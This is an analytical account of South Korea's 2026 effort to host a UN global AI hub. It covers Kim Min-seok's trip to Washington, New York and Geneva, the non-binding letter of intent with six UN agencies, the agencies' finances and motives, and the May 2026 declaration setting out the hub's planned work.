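Kim Min-seok left Seoul on 12 March 2026, two days after the task force first met, for a week in the United States and Switzerland. He was to discuss trade and investment in Washington, then promote the hub in New York and Geneva, according to Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2026), an Indian newspaper's copy of an agency report from the morning he left. He had become head of the bid committee the same week.

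The dates below are local. Seoul was 13 hours ahead of Washington and New York and eight hours ahead of Geneva, so Korean reports of the trip sometimes seem a day late. For example, the prime minister's office announced on Wednesday what had happened in Geneva on Tuesday.

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Washington | Meeting with Vice President JD Vance and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer |
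| 13 March | Washington | Unscheduled meeting with President Donald Trump |
| Between 13 and 17 March | New York | Visit to UN headquarters; planned talks with António Guterres, UNICEF and UNDP |
| By 17 March | Geneva | Separate meetings with the heads of the ILO, the IOM and the WHO |
| 17 March | Geneva | Signing of the letter of intent with six UN bodies |
| 18 March | Switzerland | Telephone call with the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin |

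### Washington

Kim met Vance and Greer at the White House on the day he left Seoul. He told Korean correspondents afterwards that the talks had covered tariffs, according to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Min-seok* (2026). Greer's office had just begun preliminary procedures against 16 economies, including South Korea, China and Japan, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. This law lets the United States impose tariffs in response to trade practices it considers unfair. Kim said South Korea must not end up worse off than other countries. Greer replied that the measure did not single South Korea out and that the country might even do better than others.

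The meeting with Trump came about by chance. Kim was at the White House on 13 March to see Paula White-Cain, the pastor who runs its faith office, and she introduced him to the president. They talked for about 20 minutes in the Oval Office without an interpreter. Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim* (2026) reports that Trump mostly wanted Kim's views on North Korea and on whether its leader wanted to talk to him. Kim offered to put his ideas in an English memorandum before leaving the country.

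Kim does not mention the hub in either account. It may still have come up, since the correspondents had good reason to ask about Trump and North Korea instead. But the omission is not surprising, because the Vance meeting was planned to cover only tariffs, South Korea's promised $350 billion investment in the United States and other bilateral business.

Kim also had a good reason to keep the subject out of these talks. In September 2025, at the Security Council debate on AI that President Lee chaired, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In January 2026 the country left the WHO, one of the organisations Kim was about to visit. Kratsios's objection seems to apply more to a platform for coordinating AI across the UN, as Kim's office had described the project on 10 March, than to a centre that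 applies AI to disease and hunger.

The hub does not need US permission, but US opposition could still harm it, because the United States has long been the largest donor to the World Food Programme, which signed the letter of intent a few days later.

### New York

Kim was still in Washington on 13 March and was in Geneva for the signing on the 17th, so his New York visit fell around a weekend, which left little time for formal meetings. He planned to visit the UN, UNICEF and UNDP and to discuss the hub with the heads of organisations, including UN Secretary-General Guterres.

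The outcome of these talks is much less clear than what happened in Geneva. The South Korean news agency Yonhap later confirmed that Kim had visited UN headquarters, but did not name the people he met there. The Lao state news agency, KPL, published Yonhap's report as *PM discusses AI hub cooperation with Swiss president* (2026). Diplomacy Beyond gives a fuller account of the trip, but it concentrates on Geneva and does not name them either. Neither Yonhap nor Diplomacy Beyond reports a response from Guterres, UNDP or UNICEF, so there is no UN account to compare with a Korean one.

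Guterres could not have promised Kim the hub, but his support would have helped because he chairs the board where the heads of the UN's organisations meet, including those he does not appoint. His office was also the natural place to ask whether the project could use the UN's name. Anything he said will carry less weight after his term ends on 31 December 2026, and a successor will be in office when South Korea hopes to open the hub. Neither he nor the UN Secretariat, the staff who work under him, signed in Geneva.

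UNDP's answer is easier to infer because it signed the letter. It may have agreed to sign during Kim's visit, but more likely it had already decided and the visit was a courtesy. UNICEF, the third planned stop, did not sign that month.

### Geneva

Before the signing, Kim met separately with Gilbert Houngbo, the director-general of the ILO, Amy Pope of the IOM and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus of the WHO. According to the prime minister's office, whose version Diplomacy Beyond follows, he set out South Korea's plan for hosting the hub and what it hoped to achieve. All three expressed support and agreed to stay in close contact on the details.

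The reported support is weak evidence on its own, because governments nearly always report support after such meetings and the head of a UN agency has little to gain from refusing a visiting prime minister in person. The agreement to keep discussing details is probably more informative, because it means the details were still open on the day of the signing or shortly before it. The best evidence of real support is that all three organisations signed the letter of intent.

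Two other signatories, the ITU and the WFP, were not on Kim's published itinerary, so other Korean officials presumably persuaded them to sign. The ITU signed even though it runs AI for Good from Geneva and had more reason than most to see the hub as a competitor.

Cha and Kim Woo-chang, who had designed the project, travelled with the prime minister, as did officials from several ministries. The delegation therefore included people who could answer agency chiefs' questions about what the hub would do.

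### The letter of intent

Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science and ICT, signed for South Korea on 17 March. His post covers digital policy, including AI. Representatives of the ILO, the IOM, the ITU, the WHO, the WFP and UNDP also signed. Kim attended the ceremony but did not sign.

The parties do not seem to have released the letter's full text. Yonhap's report, as published by KPL, describes the letter as outlining the parties' "willingness to cooperate for the launch of the global AI hub". Diplomacy Beyond uses almost the same wording but adds that the hub would be in South Korea. That addition matters because an agency can be willing to help launch a hub without having agreed where it should be. South Korea was the only state to sign, so everyone present presumably had a Korean site in mind, but only the full text would show whether the six organisations accepted one in writing.

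Diplomacy Beyond states that the letter of intent is not binding and records each agency's willingness to engage further. Breeze in Busan reported that the letter was not a treaty or a headquarters agreement and did not create a new UN body.

The title "letter of intent" alone would not prove that the document is non-binding, because in international law that depends on what the parties intended. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting, signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, were a binding agreement because they set out commitments the governments had accepted. A letter of intent with firm promises could in principle also be binding.

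The way South Korea signed the letter of intent suggests that nobody meant it to bind the state. Under the general law of treaties, a vice minister of science would normally need a document known as full powers to do that. The foreign ministry handles South Korea's treaties, and the constitution requires the National Assembly's consent for those that impose a heavy financial burden. Ministries can make lesser arrangements with foreign bodies on their own, and a letter signed by one ministry's vice minister looks like one of these.

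In substance, the signatories agreed to talk. None of the accounts mentions a sum of money, a number of staff, a deadline or a promise to deal only with South Korea. South Korea or any of the six organisations could withdraw without breaking the law. According to Diplomacy Beyond, the government and the six organisations left the hub's governance, structure and funding for later negotiations. Breeze in Busan also lists the hub's administrative autonomy, meaning how far it could run its own affairs without the Korean government's involvement.

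The letter still allowed staff at the six organisations to justify spending time on the project and gave their lawyers a text to build on. According to Breeze in Busan, the larger change was inside the Korean government. Officials could avoid awkward choices while the hub was only an ambition, but once six UN bodies had shown interest in writing, the government had to decide which ministry would lead, what legal model to use, which city to prepare and how much to spend. The hosting committee met a week later to start on this work.

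The letter was also a bigger political commitment for South Korea than for the agencies. If the talks fail, the ILO or the WHO will have lost some staff time, but the Korean government will have to explain the failure of a project that its prime minister traveled to New York and Geneva to promote.

### UNICEF's later signature

UNICEF was absent from the ceremony but had not turned the proposal down. Its executive director, Catherine Russell, visited Seoul on 28 April, and the hub was a main subject of her trip. In a written interview published in *UNICEF executive director visits Seoul to discuss AI hub partnership* (Park, 2026), Russell called UNICEF "very committed" to the project. UNICEF and South Korea were still moving towards a letter of intent at the time. In Seoul that day, Russell signed a separate commitment with the National Assembly to put children at the centre of development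 aid.

UNICEF had signed a letter of intent on the hub by 18 May, according to an article on its website, *UNICEF Executive Director Visits Korea to Reaffirm Partnership for the World's Children* (Ji, 2026). It therefore signed about six to nine weeks after the others, in time for the joint declaration of 21 May, which UNEP and UNHCR also joined.

Neither Russell nor UNICEF's article gives a reason for the delay. UNICEF's location and legal form do not explain it, since UNDP shares both and signed in March. The most ordinary explanation is that some organisations take longer than others to approve a text.

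Russell's conditions suggest another possible reason for UNICEF's delay. She told Park that the hub had to become "a credible multilateral platform", with strong governance, lasting finance and robust safeguards. She was particularly concerned about AI's risks to children, such as privacy violations, biased systems and misuse, and wanted protections built in from the start. UNICEF might well have wanted to see more of the plan before signing. However, Russell did not say that this was why it waited, and the other organisations may have raised similar points in private.

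She was also more direct about legal terms than the public accounts of the Geneva meetings. UNICEF wanted a formal staff presence inside the hub and was working towards a binding host country agreement for this before it had signed the non-binding letter of intent. It already had a liaison office in Seoul, so she apparently did not think the existing arrangements would cover staff at the hub.

Ji's article gives a UN organisation's own account of a meeting with Kim Min-seok, who received Russell at his office on 28 April. Like the Korean accounts from Geneva, it reports warm support for South Korea's leadership, but it adds that both sides agreed on a phased approach that would first build "strong legal and governance foundations". The Korean summaries of the March meetings mention details to be discussed without specifying them. Houngbo, Pope and Tedros may have asked for something similar.

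### The call with the Swiss president

On Wednesday 18 March, the day after the signing, Kim spoke by telephone for 20 minutes with Guy Parmelin, who held Switzerland's one-year rotating presidency and had requested the call. According to KPL's report, which relies on the prime minister's office, Kim described the hub as an international programme on AI technology, rules and education. He said South Korea hoped to contribute as a country strong in information technology and asked for Switzerland's interest in the project. Parmelin replied that he hoped for closer ties between the two countries and wanted to keep discussing the hub.

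The reply was polite and committed Switzerland to nothing. It is more telling that Parmelin asked for the call, and did so within a day of a ceremony in Switzerland where a foreign government had signed up six UN bodies, four of them headquartered in Geneva. International organisations bring the city thousands of jobs and give Switzerland unusual diplomatic weight for a small country. By early 2026 several of them were already cutting posts in Geneva, largely because the United States and other donors had reduced their contributions. The Swiss government had approved a support package for the city's international organisations in 2025.

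Geneva was also already doing much of what Kim described, including work on rules. The General Assembly had chosen the city to host the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In a letter of 8 June (United Nations, 2026), the Dialogue's co-chairs gave the dates as 6 and 7 July and reported that almost 200 people and organisations had submitted 366 expressions of interest in leading its thematic discussions.

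For technology and education, the UN's shared computing centre, UNICC, had its own "AI Hub", which it planned to launch in Geneva in July 2025. UNICC's *A New Artificial Intelligence Hub to Accelerate AI Deployment* (2025) describes a hub that includes a "sandbox", a secure environment where UN bodies can try out AI systems and reuse one another's data and models, and an academy that trains UN staff in AI according to their jobs. South Korea was offering similar shared infrastructure. The clearest difference is that South Korea also wanted its companies and public institutions to take part, and proposed a site where the agencies would work side by side.

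Switzerland also had its own projects. In 2024 it helped launch the International Computation and AI Network, which aims to give researchers in poorer countries access to computing power. It also planned to host an international AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

South Korea and Switzerland had competed for an international body before. In October 2012 the board of the Green Climate Fund chose Songdo as the fund's headquarters over five other cities, including Geneva. Swiss officials therefore had reason to take a Korean bid seriously. They had less to fear if the hub only created new posts in Korea than if the agencies moved existing ones there, but the accounts of the letter do not make clear which would happen.

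Kim needed Switzerland at least not to object. Switzerland is a member of all four Geneva-based organisations that signed, and it can raise questions in their assemblies when a director-general proposes spending money on an office in Korea. Kim's office had spoken openly of a headquarters eight days earlier, but in the reported conversation with Parmelin, Kim described the hub as a programme and did not mention a headquarters. He may have been trying to reassure Parmelin.

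Breeze in Busan argued that South Korea should not compete with Switzerland on neutrality. South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States and has a large share of the world's semiconductor industry, so a claim to stand outside the rivalry over AI would convince few people. The site said South Korea should instead claim only that it could host an international platform without letting any one power use it for its own ends. Kim's itinerary illustrates the difficulty, since within a week he had negotiated over American tariffs, offered Trump advice on North Korea and asked UN agencies to trust his country as a host.

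### The headlines and the signed text

The news agencies described the letter fairly carefully in the week of the signing. KPL referred to South Korea's "bid to host" the hub and described the letter as an expression of willingness. Anadolu ran Gokce's report under a looser headline, in which South Korea signed a letter of intent with six UN agencies "to host AI hub". This could be misread to mean that the UN agencies had accepted the country as host, though the report itself still described a bid.

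Korean headlines can be misread in a similar way because newspapers use the word *yuchi* (유치) both for trying to bring an event or institution to a place and for succeeding. Only a further word such as "pursue" or "confirmed" shows which is meant, and headline writers often leave it out.

In late March, Breeze in Busan wrote that South Korea had secured "the right to prepare seriously" and warned that domestic headlines might mislead readers into thinking the country had obtained an institution.

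전자신문's *[AI와 디지털전환] 유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026), a July article in the Electronic Times, calls the hub a "Geneva of the AI era" designed by South Korea in its headline and puts the UN's name back in front of "Global AI Hub". The article itself is more cautious. It opens by describing South Korea as still working to attract and build the hub, and it lists the March letter as one step in that effort.

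In March 2026 the hub had no board to choose a host, and South Korea and the six organisations had not yet agreed on what the hub would be. By contrast, South Korea could announce that it had won the bid to host the Green Climate Fund because the fund's board had made a decision.

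## Why UN agencies responded to South Korea's offer

Signing the letter of intent cost the six UN bodies nothing, so they did not need strong reasons to sign. Korean officials nevertheless regard the signing, and the joint declaration that followed in May, as a diplomatic triumph. They told the Asia Business Daily that the UN organisations lacked money and AI experts and were competing with one another, and that South Korea won them over by offering a better plan than its richer rivals. The agencies' own figures confirm the shortage of money. The rest of the account is harder to confirm, and the claim that the agencies lacked AI experts is wrong as stated.

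### The agencies' finances

The WHO originally planned to spend $5.3 billion in 2026 and 2027, but its member states approved $4.2 billion because of what the WHO called "financial constraints". The main cause was the departure of the United States, its largest contributor. Health Policy Watch reported from the World Health Assembly in May 2026 that the WHO had cut its staff by 9.4 per cent by December 2025 and that the cut would reach nearly a quarter by mid-2026. Some regions lost more. The WHO's *Programme budget 2026–2027*, a presentation on its Eastern Mediterranean region, lists 2,253 positions for 2024–25 and 1,432 for 2026–27, although many of the lost positions were probably already vacant.

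By November 2025 the worst of the uncertainty had passed. The WHO was still about $1 billion short, but it had secured 75 per cent of the money for its reduced budget, more than at the same stage of any earlier two-year period, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO says still needs another US$1bil for next budget* (2025).

The WFP was in worse financial trouble. UN News (2025) reported that it expected $6.4 billion in 2025, down from $10 billion the year before. Devex's *WFP to cut up to 30% of staff amid aid shortfall* describes an email to all staff announcing a cut of 25 to 30 per cent in the workforce, or up to 6,000 jobs. For 2026, the WFP wanted $13 billion to feed 110 million people, about a third of those facing crisis levels of hunger, but thought it might receive about half that amount.

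Most of the others also lost money when the United States cut its foreign aid in 2025. The IOM expected 30 per cent less from donors that year and said the cuts would affect more than 6,000 of its staff. UNHCR abolished about 3,500 posts. UNICEF expected its income in 2026 to be at least a fifth lower than in 2024.

Unpaid dues made things worse, mostly for the UN itself. At the end of 2025 member states owed about $1.6 billion to the UN's regular budget, and the United States owed most of it. That budget pays for the Secretariat but only a small part of the work of the nine organisations in the Korean plan, which rely on their own members' dues and on voluntary contributions. The ILO is more exposed than most, since the United States is supposed to pay 22 per cent of its dues. In January 2026 the United States also announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them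 UN bodies. None of the nine was on that list, but the United States had already given notice that it would leave the WHO.

Guterres launched the UN80 reform in March 2025, the year of the UN's 80th anniversary. It is meant to cut costs, drop outdated tasks and merge bodies whose work overlaps, and the Secretariat has planned to move posts from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities. A shared AI centre outside Geneva partly suits this programme, because nine organisations could use the same computers and engineers. But the hub would add an office while the UN is trying to reduce the number of offices, and the Seoul area is not a cheap place to post international staff. Guterres also cannot impose UN80 on the specialised agencies.

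### Would they have welcomed any funded offer?

UN organisations have accepted similar offers from other governments, including in years when their funding was better. Germany promised about $100 million for the WHO's Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence in Berlin, which opened in 2021. Italy backs UNDP's AI hub in Rome. Development banks do much the same. On 9 September 2026 the African Development Bank, which is not one of the five banks in the May declaration, signed its own letter of intent with South Korea for a Korea-Africa AI hub, according to allAfrica's *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub* (2026). An organisation can sign several such letters, and each new host is a possible donor.

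Money for a hub would do little for the agencies' main financial problem, however. In a paper for the World Health Assembly of May 2025, the WHO forecast a deficit of $581 million in its operating funds, including $317 million for the salaries of existing staff. The gap against the approved budget was only $210 million. The WHO attributed the difference mainly to donors restricting most of its money to particular purposes. Korean money for AI would be restricted in the same way, so it could pay for an engineer in Korea but not for a malaria specialist whose job had been cut in Cairo or Geneva.

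The hub would also need staff, and an agency that has just dismissed a quarter of its workforce will find it hard to justify new posts in Korea at its own expense. The cuts therefore made agencies more open to a host that would pay for nearly everything, but less able to accept an offer that required them to contribute. The published accounts of the March letter do not specify which arrangement South Korea intended.

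A better link between the cuts and the hub is that the agencies want technology to make up for lost staff. The *Executive Overview* that opens WHO's report on its results lists "adopting and scaling new technologies to deliver with a leaner workforce" among the organization's aims. The WFP likewise presented technology as a way to become more efficient when it published its plans for 2026. An agency with that goal has a reason to want AI engineers and computing power even if the offer brings no cash. This explains the agencies' interest in AI better than their choice of South Korea, since several other countries could have supplied the engineers and computing power.

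### What the agencies already did with AI

The officials who spoke to the Asia Business Daily said the UN organisations had no AI experts and so could not make their own plans. This is not true of at least five of the six organisations that signed in March.

The WFP runs HungerMap Live, a public map that shows daily estimates of how many people in more than 90 countries are not getting enough to eat. The estimates come from recent telephone surveys where the WFP has them, and otherwise from a machine-learning model that uses data such as rainfall, conflict and food prices. The WFP also works with Google on software that finds damaged buildings in satellite images after a disaster.

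The WHO's Berlin hub now develops Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, a system that searches news reports and other public material in many languages for early signs of an outbreak. Software sorts the reports, and analysts decide which ones deserve attention. UN Geneva (2026) reported that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, still presented the hub as one of the organisation's achievements at the assembly in May 2026, the same week as the declaration in Seoul.

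UNDP's Rome hub supports African companies that use AI. One of them, NextAV of Tunisia, sharpens public satellite images and takes part in the hub's scheme to help start-ups with computing power, according to UNDP. Another, DeepLeaf, has opened its model for diagnosing crops to other African developers. UNDP also has a head of digital and AI programmes.

The ITU has even less need for outsiders to explain AI. Its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, said in her *Keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit 2025* that the summit had 53 UN partners. A 2026 ITU briefing to member states also covers a database of AI standards and a joint initiative on AI for health with the WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization. The ILO's work on AI is mainly research. In May 2025 it published an index, built with a Polish state institute, of how far generative AI could take over the tasks in each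 occupation. It estimated that one in four workers had a job with some exposure to generative AI.

A weaker version of the officials' claim is more believable. These teams are small next to the organisations they serve, and each has built its own tools with its own partners. The hundreds of activities on the ITU's web portal probably include much duplication. Few of the agencies could afford a large computing centre alone. The Korean delegation's proposal for a shared platform first and separate projects for each agency afterwards directly addresses this problem.

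The charge of internal competition is also partly fair. UN bodies compete for the same donors, and compete harder when donors give less. But they already had a working group on AI, and their computing centre had a plan for a shared sandbox, before South Korea made its bid. The Korean plan may have been larger and better funded than these efforts, but the officials were wrong to suggest that nobody had considered the subject for the UN before.

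### South Korea's technology and its data

South Korea has unusual technical strengths for a country of its size. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Naver and several other Korean companies have trained their own large language models. The government will put a record 9.4 trillion won (more than 6 billion dollars) into AI in 2027, as reported by 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*. This is more than the WHO's two-year base budget.

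South Korea's public services may be more useful to health or welfare agencies than its chips. In October 2026 the World Bank held its first AI and digital summit outside the United States, in Seoul, with ministers and vice ministers from about 50 countries, including Kenya, India and Mongolia. *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시* (박, 2026) reports that the programme included visits to the state water company and to Seoul National University's hospital in Bundang to see AI in use. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon presented South Korea's AI law and industrial projects at the summit, and said the hub would launch soon. Neither Geneva nor New York lets agencies watch AI tools working in a hospital or water system in the same way.

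South Korea had also hosted several of the organisations before Kim Min-seok's trip. The WHO bases a programme there that trains people to make vaccines and other biological medicines (WHO, 2026). The World Bank launched its Korean centre on 1 December 2025 (World Bank, 2025). The next day, the ITU and two other standards bodies issued a joint statement on AI standards in Seoul, where more than 300 people from 65 countries were due to meet, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). These events were fairly ordinary, but they meant the Korean delegation was dealing with organisations that already had business in the country.

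An official in Cha Ji-ho's office told the Asia Business Daily that others recognised South Korea as a place where data could be shared safely without depending on the United States or China, but he did not say who. Such a place would be valuable to agencies that hold refugees' identities or patients' records. The claim has some basis, since South Korea has domestic cloud companies and a strict data protection law, which the European Union has accepted since 2021 as equivalent to its own.

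Independence from the United States would be harder to achieve. Korean data centres run largely on American processors, and at the time of the Gyeongju summit in 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 of them to the Korean government and Korean companies. Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services in the country, and American courts can order US companies to hand over data they store abroad. The hub could avoid that risk by using only Korean cloud services, but it would have fewer options and would still have difficulty avoiding American chips.

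The word "safely" also needs qualification. On 26 September 2025, two days after President Lee chaired the Security Council's debate on AI, a battery fire at a state data centre in Daejeon took more than 600 government services offline. The fire also destroyed a shared drive that held civil servants' work and had no outside backup. In the same year, hackers or insiders obtained the personal data of more than 20 million SK Telecom customers and more than 30 million accounts at the online retailer Coupang. An agency's security staff would surely ask about these failures, although other rich countries have had similar ones.

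### Can a US ally host the hub?

South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States, which keeps about 28,500 troops there, so a government that distrusts American influence over AI might also distrust a UN centre in South Korea. This worry has grown since March. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international control of AI and boasted of the American lead (헤럴드경제 미주판, *미 “규제 반대”·유럽 “제3의 길”…유엔 달군 AI 패권 전쟁*, 2026). In July, China had launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). Developing countries that want help with AI now have a Chinese alternative, and some may prefer it.

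Breeze in Busan advised South Korea not to claim neutrality. It argued that international institutions need a host that is predictable, competent and clear about the law, and that does not repeatedly bend their work to its own short-term interests, but that the host does not always have to be neutral. On this view, South Korea could even benefit from comparison with the great powers, since a hub in the United States or China would look much more like one side's project.

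The argument is the site's own, and no UN body seems to have endorsed it, but the UN's history supports it fairly well. Neutral Switzerland and Austria host many UN offices, but the UN's headquarters are in New York, the WFP is in Rome and the WHO's pandemic hub is in Berlin, all in NATO countries. The Green Climate Fund, which needs the trust of both rich and poor countries, has been based in Songdo, South Korea, for more than a decade.

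South Korea looks like a less predictable host than it would have a few years ago. A UN lawyer could see Yoon's declaration of martial law as a warning, or could note that lawmakers voted it down within hours. International organisations in the country kept their legal protections through the crisis. The more practical question is probably whether a future government would keep paying for a project so closely associated with the current one.

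Breeze in Busan also said the case would be convincing if the hub were accessible to many countries, had transparent legal terms and a clear multilateral mandate, and kept some distance from the promotion of Korean industry. The Korean debate conflicts most with the last condition. Writing in 전자신문 in July, Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company 42Maru, warned that the hub would be a mere diplomatic symbol if it was not connected to domestic industry. He wanted formal arrangements for Korean companies to carry out the hub's public projects and trials, and a separate route for them into the international public market.

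His proposal would be normal in a national industrial programme, but at a UN centre it would raise problems under procurement rules, because UN bodies normally have to let suppliers from different countries compete. It would also give critics a better argument than the alliance does. A health ministry in Africa may not care about South Korea's defence treaties, but it would have reason to care if the hub steered it towards a Korean product.

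### The seven claimed bidders

The officials said that seven countries competed to host the hub: South Korea, the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. They said that the other countries offered the organisations far larger contributions, and that American and European staff preferred to stay in the West. One senior official said that South Korea won through "competence and vision".

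If this account is right, it is important evidence about the agencies' motives, because agencies that only wanted money would have chosen another bidder. But it comes entirely from the presidential office, the government and the Democratic Party, as reported in one newspaper article. No other government and no UN body appears to have confirmed the contest. The article does not give the amount of any offer, including South Korea's, or the dates or recipients of the bids.

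It is also doubtful that a contest took place in the usual sense, because nobody had published a call for bids and the hub had no board to compare them. The United States is an odd name on the list, since a large American contribution to win a UN AI centre would have been a sharp reversal after its stance on international control of AI and its exit from the WHO.

Switzerland is a more plausible rival, since it already co-convened AI for Good and had an obvious interest in keeping such work in Geneva. But Kim Min-seok asked the Swiss president for support the day after the signing, which Digital Watch's *South Korea seeks support for global AI hub* describes as part of an effort to win backing for the project. A government can ask a defeated rival for support, but neither side's reported remarks mention a defeat.

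The officials may have been describing something looser than a formal competition. China was preparing its own organisation, the Emirates had promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa in November 2025, and India hosted a global AI summit in February 2026. All three were offering money or a venue for international work on AI, and agency staff may well have told the Korean delegation about such offers. In that case, "seven countries competed" would exaggerate a real situation, and the other six would not have lost anything, because the agencies remained free to work with them.

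The story suited the officials who told it, because it made the achievement look larger and reassured taxpayers that South Korea had not bought it. The same officials said that senior figures in the White House, the UN Secretary-General and the Swiss president had all called the Korean plan innovative. The published summary of the Swiss president's call contains no comparable praise. The officials also contrasted the few months that South Korea needed with the years that the UN usually spends reviewing the articles of an agreement. That comparison is misleading because the March and May documents were non-binding and the slow review had not begun.

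### What the agencies themselves said

In public, the agency heads have mostly said the work itself is why they are interested. At the May ceremony, Bogdan-Martin warned that "unchecked AI divides risk becoming AI-driven inequalities" and called initiatives like the hub essential, according to the ITU. The same day, ILO director-general Gilbert Houngbo told the Korean labour minister that countries had to cooperate to create good jobs and keep the transition to AI centred on people, according to Asia Business Daily's *Minister Kim Younghoon Proposes Expanded Labor Cooperation in AI Era* (2026).

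These statements support one explanation that Korean officials also give, that the idea of an AI basic society matched what the UN already believed. UNDP had made a similar case before Lee took the idea to New York. When the Rome hub opened in June 2025, *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution* (Neto, 2025) said that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030 but that only a tenth of the gain would reach developing countries outside China. The Korean delegation needed to bring a proposal, some money and a senior politician, but it did not have to persuade anyone that poorer countries should share in AI.

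The agencies use such language with other hosts too, so it does not explain why they chose South Korea. In July 2026 UNDP's administrator, Alexander De Croo, spent three days at China's main AI conference in Shanghai to strengthen cooperation on what UNDP (2026) called "responsible and inclusive AI development". He went as part of Guterres's delegation, two months after UNDP joined the declaration in Seoul.

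The agency heads were more discreet about money in their statements, as one would expect from organisations addressing a donor. Catherine Russell of UNICEF asked for lasting finance for the hub, which suggests that she was unsure who would pay for it after the first few years. Only the Korean officials have said that the agencies lacked AI experts, trusted South Korea with data more than the United States or China, or had turned down a richer bidder, and no agency head has said so publicly.

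Houngbo came closest to connecting the hub with South Korea's contributions to his agency. When he met President Lee on 22 May, he said the ILO was ready to take an active part, then thanked South Korea for its contributions and noted that it was among the ILO's ten largest contributors, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Tells ILO Director-General*. The president asked him to bear those contributions in mind and hire more Koreans. *South Korea and ILO Strengthen Cooperation for 'Decent Work' in Developing Nations* (Lee, 2026) reports that less than three weeks later the labour ministry announced 16.6 billion won over three years, a little over 10 million dollars, for joint work with the ILO in developing countries. The money was for a separate programme, and nothing indicates that either side made the funding or the ILO's support for the hub conditional on the other. But the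 ILO had good reason to keep a growing donor happy while its largest one was paying late.

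## The May 2026 declaration and the planned work of the hub

On 21 May 2026, nine weeks after the signing in Geneva, Kim Min-seok and several ministries held a "vision declaration ceremony" for the hub at the Grand Hyatt hotel in Seoul. The six UN bodies that had signed the letter of intent took part, along with UNEP, UNHCR, UNICEF and five development banks: the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank (ADB), the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration (CABEI).

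Digital Today gives the fullest public account of the joint statement. Its slogan is "AI for all, AI to solve global challenges". The first half repeats what President Lee told the General Assembly in September 2025, and the second half gives the hub a narrower purpose. The new members suit that purpose, because the statement lists climate and refugees among the problems to address and they include the UN's environment programme and refugee agency, neither of which had signed in March.

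Amy Pope of the IOM, Gilbert Houngbo of the ILO, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the ITU and Alexander De Croo of UNDP gave speeches and promised to cooperate. (Digital Today's English text names De Croo's predecessor, Achim Steiner, but prints De Croo's name beside it in Korean.) All four lead organisations that had already signed in March. The WHO's director-general probably stayed in Geneva for its annual assembly, which was meeting there that week.

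Bogdan-Martin also met the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, that afternoon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baekgang Hoon Discusses Expanding Cooperation with ITU Secretary-General* (Bae's name is wrong in the headline). Houngbo met the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, who hoped that South Korea and the ILO could jointly present a way to adopt AI that also protects workers' rights, Asia Business Daily reported.

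The May statement described what the hub would do and promised a plan for doing it, whereas the letter of intent had recorded only a willingness to cooperate. Digital Today's account mentions no budget, deadline or number of staff.

### Three kinds of work

The statement gives the hub roles in policy and standards, in sharing, and in building things. Under the policy role, the hub would help developing countries adopt AI and would draw up technical standards and guidelines. A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as one for how clinics record a diagnosis so that software from different suppliers can read it.

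A health ministry buying an AI tool for reading chest X-rays currently has to decide for itself what evidence to demand from the seller. A guideline could advise it to test the tool on X-rays from its own hospitals, count the tuberculosis cases the tool misses and keep a doctor responsible for the diagnosis. The hub could be a good place to write such a guideline because it would have health, telecommunications and development staff in one building. The guideline would be voluntary, as even ITU standards are until a country writes them into law or a buyer writes them into a contract. ITU members approve those standards through the ITU's own procedures, so the hub would probably supply drafts and test results to bodies like the ITU rather than issue formal standards itself.

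Kim Dong-hwan, the head of the AI company 42Maru, wants this role to be larger. In his July article in 전자신문, he proposed that countries use the hub to discuss ethical principles, safety tests, the use of AI in government and the management of "high-impact" AI, the term in South Korean law for systems that can seriously affect people's lives or rights. South Korea would then lead in setting rules instead of accepting other countries' rules. This would involve the hub in the kind of negotiation that already takes place in Geneva and New York, and that the United States most dislikes.

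Under the sharing role, the organisations and countries would set up ways to exchange data, models and demonstration cases. Data is the hardest to share, because much of what the agencies hold concerns refugees, patients or children. Models are easy to copy, but one trained on farms in one country may fail on farms in another. Demonstration cases, which are records of where somebody tried a tool and what happened, are the easiest to share but may be the most neglected, since organisations prefer to publicise successes. If UNHCR found that a translation tool did not work for a dialect spoken in one of its camps, the IOM could avoid paying to repeat the test.

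The published accounts do not explain how the hub would handle sensitive data. One established technique is federated learning, in which each agency trains a copy of a model on its own computers and sends only the changes to the model's internal numbers to a central computer, which averages them into a shared model. This reduces the risk of exposure because the records never leave the agency, but attackers can sometimes reconstruct parts of the records from those changes.

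In its building role, the hub would develop tools and models and deploy them in real settings. This is its most expensive task because it requires engineers, computing power and a country willing to be the test site. Kim Dong-hwan expects the hub's reputation to depend on this work, arguing that people will judge the hub by the practical problems it solves rather than by whether it owns powerful models. He is probably right, since the agencies can already rent powerful models from several companies.

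### A platform first, then each agency's own projects

The South Korean delegation proposed doing the work in two stages, according to the officials who spoke to Asia Business Daily. The UN would first build a joint AI platform with its own specialists, so that the agencies worked within one system. Each agency would then apply AI in its own projects. The plan promised in the May statement may divide the work differently.

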